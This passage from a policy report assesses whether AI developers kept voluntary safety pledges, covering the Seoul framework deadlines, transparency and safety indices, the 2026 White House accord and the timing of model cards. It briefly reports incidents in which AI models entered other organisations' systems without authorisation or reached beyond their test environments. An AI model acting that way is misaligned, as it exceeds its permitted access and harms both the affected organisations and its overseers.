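Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other companies. This largely repeats the result for early signatories, because all six members had signed in July 2023. Inflection, the only company in the first round that was not a member, scored below the average for the September group. (It is a poor test, however, because Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024.)

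Wang and colleagues also gave points for membership itself, which they accepted as evidence that a company shared information with other companies and belonged to a forum that shares information on risks. Those two indicators are worth 7 percentage points, so they could explain about a fifth of the 34-point gap.

Much of the rest probably comes from differences that existed before anyone signed. The members were large or well-funded companies building frontier models, which were the main subject of the promises, and they could afford staff to write long public reports. The Forum may also have helped, since it publishes technical advice on meeting such commitments, but these scores cannot separate its help from the kind of company that joins. All 16 companies in the study had signed, so it has no comparison group.

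### The Munich accord on elections

Companies also had several chances to explain what they had done under a joint promise about elections. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and other technology companies agreed to take "reasonable precautions" against the use of AI to disrupt elections, according to *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024). They made eight commitments, which included assessing their models for election risks, detecting deceptive content on their platforms and educating the public.

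One of the eight commitments in the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* was to be transparent with the public about how the company deals with deceptive content. A signatory that told the public nothing therefore broke at least that commitment. Most of the White House promises did not require companies to tell the public what they were doing.

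The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined all 27 signatories' reporting on three occasions. In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to ask them about their progress. In September the accord's website published the updates that companies chose to submit. The Brennan Center sent its own request in December.

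About 85% of the companies gave Senator Warner some information. Fewer than half sent an update to the website, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center. Six companies reported all three times: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. A senator can call hearings and propose laws, which may be why so many more companies answered Warner. That would fit Short and Toffel's finding that surveillance by regulators helps companies keep their promises. But Warner also asked first, and some companies may have felt they had nothing to add later.

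The companies that reported covered an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments. Replies to the senator covered 75%. The Brennan Center took the companies' claims at face value and rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met, with unreported commitments in the last group. It recorded "not applicable" when a commitment didn't fit a company's business, which is fairer than awarding or refusing a point. For example, it did not expect Arm, which designs computer chips, to have rules about election videos.

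The ratings in the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) depended heavily on what companies chose to write. According to its methodological appendix, 65.5% of the "not met" ratings came from companies that had filed no report. Google's work on public education got two different ratings. Its update for the website mentioned support for media literacy in general terms, so the Brennan Center rated the commitment as partly met. Google's letter to Warner described election information panels and €25 million for media literacy programmes, and the same commitment counted as met.

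The Brennan Center also published the emails, which show how differently companies answered the same request. The request also covered the White House commitments for companies that had signed them. Google and OpenAI went through all eight in order. Microsoft wrote only about elections, and said it had trained more than 3,000 people in over 20 countries to recognise and respond to AI fakes. ElevenLabs replied within hours, mainly with a link to an earlier update. Stability AI first asked for a phone call to give context off the record, so part of its explanation may not be public.

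Even the detailed replies mostly counted activities. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of US election candidates and other leading politicians in the month before the 2024 election. This is evidence that the safeguard worked at least some of the time, but outsiders can't check the number, and it doesn't include the requests that got through. It also doesn't show that the accord led OpenAI to build the safeguard, since a fake picture of a candidate would have embarrassed the company even without the accord.

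The Brennan Center noted no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the result of any major election in 2024. That outcome is not evidence that the accord worked, because nobody knows how much deception there would have been without it.

### The Transparency Index, 2023 to 2025

A repeated scorecard can at least show change over time. The longest-running one for AI models is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities launched in October 2023. (A foundation model is a large model that can serve as the basis for many products.) The researchers scored ten companies on 100 questions about how the companies build their models, how the models work and how people use them. The highest scores ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

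There have been three editions so far:

| Edition | Companies | Average out of 100 | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | The companies, in reports to the researchers |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | Seven companies for themselves, the researchers for the other six |

Scores rose after the 2023 White House commitments, including at companies that had not signed them. All eight companies that appeared in both of the first two editions raised their scores, by an average of 19 points. AI21 Labs, which never signed, gained 50 points, while OpenAI, one of the first to sign, gained one. This is hard to explain if signing caused most of the rise.

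The change in method is a better explanation. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked the companies to report it, and some disclosed information they had not published before. A direct request for specific facts, with a public score attached, may have led to more disclosure than a general promise to be open. But even the first edition came out three months after the first companies signed, so this index has no score from before the pledge either.

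By December 2025 the average had fallen to 40, which Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) called a significant decline. Part of the fall came from a change in the companies included. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new, and Stanford HAI reported that xAI and Midjourney scored only 14 each. But the newcomers don't explain the whole fall. Even if all four had scored 14, the other nine would have averaged only about 52, compared with 58 for the companies in the previous edition.

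The questions also changed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) added new ones on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use, so a company that published exactly the same information in both years could have lost points. Companies also did not always write their own model reports. The researchers prepared Anthropic's, for example, while OpenAI and Google submitted their own (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). A company that writes its own report can include facts that a researcher would miss.

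Companies seem to have become less open between 2024 and 2025, but the 18-point fall probably exaggerates the change. The decline came after the Seoul commitments of May 2024, so the commitments did not prevent it, though openness might have declined further without them.

A company's business model may affect its transparency more than the statements it has signed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies selling mainly to other businesses were considerably more transparent in 2025 than the other nine. On questions about how they built their models, the four averaged about five times as many points. Business customers may insist on knowing where a model's data came from, and can buy elsewhere if the company won't tell them.

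### The AI Safety Index, 2024 to 2026

The other repeated scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), is in its fourth edition and covers safety more broadly. Outside experts use public documents and companies' survey answers to grade the companies on subjects such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very powerful AI. The institute is not neutral, since it organised the 2023 call for a pause, but it leaves the grading to the experts.

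The grades of the five main frontier developers were:

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | C | D+ | D+ | F | D- |
| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | C+ | C | C- | D | D |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | C+ | C+ | C | D | D |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

All five developers improved between the first two editions. After that, Anthropic stayed level, Google DeepMind and Meta rose a little, and xAI fell. The first edition came out after both the White House and Seoul commitments, so the index can't show their immediate effect, only whether signatories kept improving. xAI, which signed in Seoul, had a lower grade in July 2026 than in the first edition.

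Small changes in grade mean little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C in July 2026 because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the boundary at 2.3. The number of indicators changed in every edition, and the panel assigns letter grades by judgement, so a new member or a stricter standard could move a grade by more than 0.03. The evidence changed too. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five leading companies took part in the survey for the first time in December 2025. A company that starts answering questions may get a better grade without changing how it develops AI.

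The July 2026 grades also suggest that companies find it easier to disclose safety work than to do it. All nine got a better grade for sharing information than for "existential safety", which covers preparations for AI that might escape human control. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety, and Meta got a D+ and an F. The comparison is rough, because any company can publish a document but nobody yet knows how to control such AI reliably. The scores also do not certify how safely individual models perform, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out.

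An overall grade can also hide a broken promise. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. Yet Anthropic kept its C+ and Meta's grade went up. A pledge to pause is among the most demanding a developer can make, but the index has 37 indicators, so a company that drops the pledge can make up for it with better results on others.

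## Promises with a date: was the work done on time?

A deadline makes it easier to tell whether a company has broken a promise. The White House promises of 2023 had no deadlines, so a signatory that had done nothing could always say it hadn't started yet. A deadline also helps show whether the promise caused a company to act, because a company that was going to act anyway has little reason to do so around that date.

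Suppose again that an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a statement changed what the invented company Halden AI did. Halden promises a safety policy by February 2025 and publishes one that month. If it was planning a policy anyway, and was equally likely to publish in any month over three years, the chance of it publishing that February was 1 in 36. If it was working to the deadline, the chance might be 60%. The observer's estimate should then rise from 20% to 84%, whereas an undated policy, in the earlier example, raised it only to 27%. But this is evidence only about timing, because Halden might still have published a policy in 2026 without the promise.

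### The Seoul deadline

The best test of this kind is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024 and four more joined later. In the text reproduced by AGORA, the companies promised to show how they were keeping their commitments by "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit. That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, which gave the original 16 a little under nine months.

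Each company that signed committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the model's risks below the thresholds in the company's framework. The signatories also agreed to explain how they had chosen their thresholds and to give specific examples of intolerable situations. According to a note at the end, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

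METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, proposed such policies in 2023 and has compared them since. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had published one by December 2025 and records which of nine common elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development, each policy contained. The last column below gives the number of these elements in each policy.

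| Company | First framework | Published by the deadline? | Elements (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes, before Seoul | 9 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes, before Seoul | 9 |
| Google | May 2024 | Yes, four days before Seoul | 9 |
| Naver | June 2024 | Yes | 5 |
| G42 | February 2025 | Yes | 9 |
| Meta | February 2025 | Yes | 9 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Yes | 9 |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Yes | 8 |
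| Cohere | February 2025 | Yes | 4 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | Draft only | 6 |
| IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | Not on METR's list | No | |
| Magic (joined later) | July 2024 | Yes | 7 |
| Nvidia (joined later) | Early 2025 | Around the deadline | 5 |
| 01.AI, MiniMax (joined later) | Not on METR's list | No | |

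Three of the original 16 companies had a framework before Seoul, and ten had one by the deadline, if xAI's draft counts. The number was still ten in December 2025.

xAI's draft is a doubtful case. xAI wrote that the draft covered only future models not yet in development, and promised a revised version within three months. In May 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, pointed out that xAI had missed this second, self-imposed deadline. xAI published the final version in August.

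None of the six companies that missed the deadline had appeared on METR's list ten months later. The Seoul commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and several of the six could reasonably say that they had no such model. Inflection, for example, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the summit. But all six signed under that definition, and a company with no such model could have published a page saying so. With no penalty for being late, the companies may have felt much less pressure to keep the promise once the summit was over and journalists had stopped asking.

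### How much of the change came from Seoul

The share of the original signatories with a framework rose from 19% (3 of 16) to 63% (10 of 16). This increase of 44 percentage points is the simplest estimate of the effect of the Seoul commitments, but it is probably too high because companies had begun to publish frameworks before the summit.

Three companies published a framework in the eight months before Seoul. At that pace, about three more would have done so by the deadline without the commitments. Seven more did, so the commitments might account for about four companies, or 23 points. But Google DeepMind, which published its framework four days before the summit, may have done so because the summit was coming. If so, its framework counts toward the effect rather than the earlier trend, and the estimate rises to about six companies, or 36 points. With so few companies, reclassifying one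 changes the estimate a lot.

The timing is stronger evidence. Six of the seven new frameworks, those from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, appeared in February 2025, the month of the deadline. If each of the seven companies had picked one of the nine available months at random, the chance of at least six picking the last one would be about 1 in 84,000. Companies don't choose at random, because they watch each other and a summit is a good moment for publicity. Even so, it is hard to explain why six companies published in the same month without the deadline they had all accepted.

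A comparison with companies that didn't sign seems to support this. All 12 companies on METR's list had signed the Seoul commitments, either at the summit or later. Well-known developers that had not signed, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, were not on it. (Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had not signed either, published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025, but METR did not include it.)

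Nearly all the prominent developers that didn't sign are Chinese, which complicates this comparison. Three Chinese developers did sign (Zhipu.ai, 01.AI and MiniMax), but none of them is on the list, so signing made no visible difference among Chinese developers. Seven of the nine American companies that signed at Seoul have a framework, compared with three of the seven from other countries. Pressure from journalists, customers or lawmakers at home may determine whether a company that signs publishes anything.

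Some of the signatories would soon have needed a framework anyway. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one. Seoul's lasting effect on Meta, Microsoft and xAI may therefore be that they published a framework about a year before they had to. (If California's lawmakers took the idea from Seoul, the effect was larger, but indirect.) The law applies only to developers with very large training runs and more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it probably doesn't cover Cohere, G42 or Naver. Seoul is more likely to have had a lasting effect on those three, but Cohere and Naver have two of the thinnest frameworks on the list.

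### Weak frameworks count too

A company could meet the deadline with a poor document. METR's comparison shows which elements companies were readiest to include:

| Element | Frameworks that contain it (of 12) | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | |
| Accountability | 12 | |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
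| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Every company was willing to describe its safeguards and to say it would update its policy. Fewer would commit to halting a model's development, which could mean losing a product. This fits the prediction that signatories mostly keep the promises that require little sacrifice.

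Signatories of the Seoul commitments agreed to set thresholds and to promise to stop both development and deployment if necessary. In METR's comparison, only Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all three elements. By that standard, six of the original 16 signatories (38%), rather than ten, did the core of what they promised. This standard may be slightly harsh, because the Seoul text allows thresholds based on something other than a model's capabilities, such as an estimate of risk.

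METR recorded whether an element was present, and some of the elements are weak. xAI's framework outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", which leaves it free not to use them. Cohere concentrates on serious harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, rather than the catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, that most of the other frameworks cover.

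The frameworks that Meta and Google published just before the Paris summit contained larger loopholes. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of the safeguards "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". That condition would make sense in an assurance game, but the Seoul commitments don't include it. They allow companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, with no provision for dropping a safeguard because a competitor never had it.

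Two organisations have tried to grade the frameworks. One of them, the Midas Project, launched an online tracker as the Paris summit began, giving each signatory a letter grade. The tracker's author found both compliance and quality disappointing, and thought the frameworks differed mostly in how vague they were. The author also warned readers not to take the grades too seriously, since they were one person's opinion.

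SaferAI, a French nonprofit, used a more systematic method. In an assessment published in December 2025, its researchers took principles of risk management from other safety-critical industries and turned them into 65 criteria. These fall into four groups:

- how a company identifies risks
- how it analyses and evaluates them
- how it reduces them
- who in the company is responsible

The 12 frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. In an earlier round in July 2025, Anthropic had scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 52% if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion from the other frameworks. So even the leading companies could improve considerably just by adopting practices their rivals had already written down.

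Many of the criteria ask for more than the Seoul commitments did, so a company that scored 35% didn't necessarily break 65% of its promises. For example, SaferAI wanted companies to state the highest probability of a disaster they would accept, as regulators in some other industries do, and hardly any company had. A critic could also object that nobody yet knows how to estimate such a probability for AI, so a company that published a number might only be pretending to be precise.

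SaferAI also found that companies generally failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, although METR had found conditions for halting development in eight frameworks. Both findings can be right, because METR would count a company's promise to stop if it can't reduce a risk enough, even if the company doesn't name a test result that would make it stop. The Seoul text supports SaferAI's stricter reading because it calls for thresholds that someone can check.

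Both assessments graded written frameworks, and several developers have since weakened theirs. A company could also be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. The Seoul deadline is good evidence that a joint statement with a date can get companies to publish something, but much weaker evidence that they became safer.

### The White House accord of September 2026

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Its substance is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The accord followed a series of accidents. According to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment.

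The commitment calls for four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. It looks for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
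4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The four layers are less demanding than the Seoul commitments in one respect. They determine who checks a company's controls but don't set a level of risk at which the company must stop, so a developer could set up all four and still decide for itself how much danger to accept.

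The accord also contains no penalties. When Trump called it "morally binding", he praised the companies for policing themselves. According to Duball, he also told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models, which is in tension with the promise to hire outside auditors. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

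People involved in the accord disagreed about how much it had settled. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord soon had a body to follow it up, unlike the White House promises of 2023. Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on three risks: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity,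 and control of the models themselves (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It also told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

### The dates agreed on 3 December

The accord had no deadlines, but on 3 December 2026 the task force met representatives of the six companies and they agreed on the dates below. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, was listed in xAI's place. The dates come from a White House statement, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

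| Deadline | What each company committed to | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The name of its head, whom it reports to, and its power to get problems fixed |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, what it may examine and whether it may publish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap |
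| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The standards, or an auditor's confirmation of them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors, which will check whether the company is keeping to the accord | The committee's members, the date and a summary of its findings |

The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that the companies must also draft cybersecurity and biosecurity plans by the end of December.

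Semafor, which first reported the dates, said the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). That seems fair, since a broken promise to hire an auditor by a certain day is easy to notice. But the dates apply to the easiest steps. A company has to hire an auditor by 31 December, but the audit itself has no deadline. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the White House described the measures as ones the companies "will aim" to meet, and that it did not define the "critical areas" in which they must watch their models. Only the roadmap has to be public, so a company could skip everything else on the list without outsiders finding out.

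Some of the six had parts of this in place before the meeting:

| Layer | Which companies come closest already |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | All six have a published framework. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also state in theirs when they will test models. |
| Internal team that checks the controls | OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, which reviews and approves its descriptions of possible severe harms. |
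| Outside auditor | Anthropic has admitted evaluators from METR, and OpenAI has agreements with four outside assessors. |
| Independent board committee | OpenAI's board has had a committee on safety and security since 2024. |

Public evidence does not show that any company fully meets all four. For example, an evaluator who tests models may not be doing the same job as an auditor who checks a company's controls, and an advisory group that helps set the rules is not obviously independent of them. OpenAI comes closest, but its record also shows the risk of judging a company by its committees. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI already had its advisory group and its board committee by then.

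The companies agreed to these dates in the same week that Congress received two new proposals for strict AI laws. Hashim and colleagues describe three serious bills now under discussion, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. This timing roughly fits the argument Maxwell and colleagues made from the chemical industry, that companies offer more when a law becomes more likely. But the accord itself fits Lyon's rival account, in which companies make pledges when a law is out of reach. In September, Duball reported, Congress was at an impasse and Trump opposed legislation. The companies may also have agreed to the dates in December simply because the task force was only two months old and had needed time to organise a meeting.

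If all six companies have auditors by the new year, the accord will deserve more credit for some than for others. Before they or their companies signed anything at the White House, Amodei and Altman had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so an auditor at Anthropic or OpenAI would be weak evidence that the accord had an effect. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX made no such promise in September. If several of them announce an auditor in the last days of December, the timing would suggest that the deadline prompted them, as it did in February 2025. Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the accord, offer a rough comparison. If they hire similar auditors at the same time, something other than the accord is probably the reason, unless they are copying the companies that signed.

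## Release records: model cards and testing before launch

A developer can publish a careful safety framework and then ignore it once a product is ready. Release records help show whether that happens. For each major model, one can check whether its model card was public by launch day and whether anyone outside the company had tested the model by then.

This check is stricter than the promises. The signatories of the 2023 White House commitments promised reports on their significant new models, and the Seoul signatories promised to be open about their testing, but neither text requires a report on launch day. A model card published three weeks after launch may therefore satisfy the promise as written, but it is of little use to anyone who wants to know about a danger before millions of people have the model.

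The table covers major releases by the five main developers since 2024 and relies mostly on the companies' own model cards and announcements. The UK institute is the government's AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The US centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also began as an AI Safety Institute. Apollo Research tests models for deception. A dash means the detail is unconfirmed.

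| Model | Launch | Model card | Results of dangerous-capability tests | Outside evaluators before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 87 days later | Yes | Individual experts; METR and Apollo Research only afterwards |
| o1 | 5 Dec 2024 | Same day | Yes | UK institute, US centre, Apollo Research |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 Feb 2025 | Same day | Yes | METR, Apollo Research |
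| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | None | No | None named |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | Same day | Yes | UK institute, US centre, METR, Apollo Research |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 Mar 2026 | Same day | Yes | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early Sept 2026 | – | – | UK institute |
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 Mar 2024 | Same day | Yes | No government institute |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | Same day | Yes | UK institute |
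| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Same day | Yes | UK institute, US centre, Apollo Research |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | Same day | Yes | UK institute |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 Sept 2026 | – | – | US organisations, but not the UK institute |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | – | – | UK institute |
| **Google** | | | | |
| Gemini Ultra | 8 Feb 2024 | Two months earlier | Tests mentioned, no results | UK institute had access |
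| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | 22 days later | Yes, after 34 days | None named; UK institute only afterwards |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | Same day | Yes | UK institute, Apollo Research |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By Oct 2026 | Oct 2026 | – | – |
| **Meta** | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | Same day | Yes, in a paper | None named |
| Llama 4 | 5 Apr 2025 | Same day | Tests mentioned, no results | None named |
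| Muse Spark 1.1 | By Aug 2026 | – | – | Irregular, a security company; timing unconfirmed |
| **xAI** | | | | |
| Grok 2 | 13 Aug 2024 | None | No | None named |
| Grok 3 | 17 Feb 2025 | None | No | None named |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 42 days later | Yes | – |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 Nov 2025 | Same day | Yes | – |
| Grok 4.20 | By Apr 2026 | 7 Apr 2026 | Yes | – |

Of the 18 releases from 2024 and 2025, 12 had a report by launch day, three got one later and three got none. Thirteen of the 15 reports eventually came with results of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or hacking. At least eight of the 18 models went to a named outside evaluator before launch, and all eight came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. By the end of 2025, those three companies were routinely naming outside evaluators when they launched a flagship model. Choosing different releases would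 change the counts, but probably not the gap between these three companies and the other two.

The promises can't be the only cause of this. OpenAI's GPT-4 card came out in March 2023, four months before the first White House commitments, and already described outside testing, including work by the group that became METR.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it said the model beat its rivals on standard tests by "meaningful margins" but published no safety report. Tulsee Doshi, who ran the Gemini product, told TechCrunch on 3 April that Google had already tested the model for safety. She called the release "experimental" and said Google would publish a model card at the production launch. But TIME pointed out that Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

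Google released the rest slowly, according to a timeline in PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. On 9 April Google did not answer when Fortune asked whether the UK institute had been involved. The model card appeared a week later, with no mention of outside testing. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". On 28 April Google replaced it with a 17-page version. In it, Google reported "significant" but not yet dangerous gains in areas including hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

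On 29 August, 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter that PauseAI, a campaign group, had organised. As Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reported, they asked Google to do three things:

- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- publish safety reports on a set timetable
- name the outside testers and say when they did their work

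Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. It said its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". It told TIME that the testers were Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and the UK institute. But the institute had received the model only after its release.

Google can reasonably defend publishing the model card late, since the Seoul text sets no date and Google says it ran its own tests before launch. Its silence about outside testers is harder to defend, because the signatories had promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders were involved in their testing, and Google took five months to do so. Giving the UK institute late access may be the more serious failure, because the Bletchley promise was meant to let governments test models before release.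 The parliamentarians could not have said much about this in their letter, as Google had not yet disclosed it.

The British government's response was milder. When asked in July 2025 whether Google had complied, the minister Feryal Clark said the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025).

Google did better with its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, publishing a model card on launch day and giving the UK institute access to the model beforehand. The criticism may well have contributed, but so may the new laws that were about to require such reports.

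### GPT-4.1

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a model card on 14 April 2025, two days before Google's late card appeared. A spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model" and so would not get one, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). A month later, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, argued that GPT-4.1 did not offer new ways of interacting with the model or surpass o3, OpenAI's best reasoning model. OpenAI then opened a website for its safety test results and promised to publish them more often.

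OpenAI is probably right about the wording, since the White House and Seoul promises covered only frontier models. But OpenAI itself decided that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and did not publish the tests that would let others check that decision. GPT-4.1 also beat some of OpenAI's existing models at programming, a skill that matters for hacking.

OpenAI had less of an excuse for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. TIME reported that OpenAI launched it in February 2025 after what the company called "rigorous safety testing", but published the safety report 22 days later. That is as long as Google took with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nobody in Parliament wrote a letter about it. (PauseAI UK said it had concentrated on Google because DeepMind is based in London.)

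After the missing card, OpenAI published one for o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, the day they launched. OpenAI reported that neither model had reached its "High" threshold for biological and chemical, cybersecurity or self-improvement risks. GPT-5 also had a card on launch day.

### Grok 4

xAI's lapse was the worst of the three, because Grok 4 was plainly a frontier model and the company gave no reason for publishing nothing. xAI had not signed the White House commitments but had signed at Seoul. It did not respond when Fortune asked whether a card existed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

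Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called this "reckless". According to Futurism, he accepted that Google and OpenAI had problems of their own, but said they at least assessed safety before deployment and documented their findings. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that it was "false" to say the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Neither man is a neutral witness, and outsiders could not settle the dispute without a model card.

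xAI published its first model card, dated 20 August 2025, six weeks after the launch. It contained results on biology, chemistry and hacking, which makes Hendrycks' account more plausible, though it does not prove that xAI ran those tests before July. The framework that came out with it drew criticism too. xAI would accept a model for release if it lied in fewer than half the cases on a test of dishonesty called MASK. According to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, that test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

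Since then xAI has behaved more like its rivals. It published a model card for Grok 4.1 on launch day, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation.

Meta has attracted less attention than Google, although it published less about Llama 4 than Google eventually did about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's model card came out on time, so checking dates alone would miss how much less it disclosed.

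### The promise made at Bletchley

Promises to let governments test models before release are harder to check, because nobody published the terms of the main promise. Rishi Sunak announced it at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 as a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies to work together on this testing. Accounts differ even about which developers agreed. Computer Weekly counted four, while another report of Sunak's speech listed eight.

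By February 2024 the UK institute had received pre-release access to Gemini Ultra. But the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a risk, according to The Verge's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*. No policy prevented a company from releasing a model that tests had shown to be risky.

Two months later Politico reported that neither OpenAI nor Meta had given the institute access to its next models. Anthropic had not yet allowed pre-release testing either, though it said it was working with the institute. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, complained that companies could not be "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction, and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

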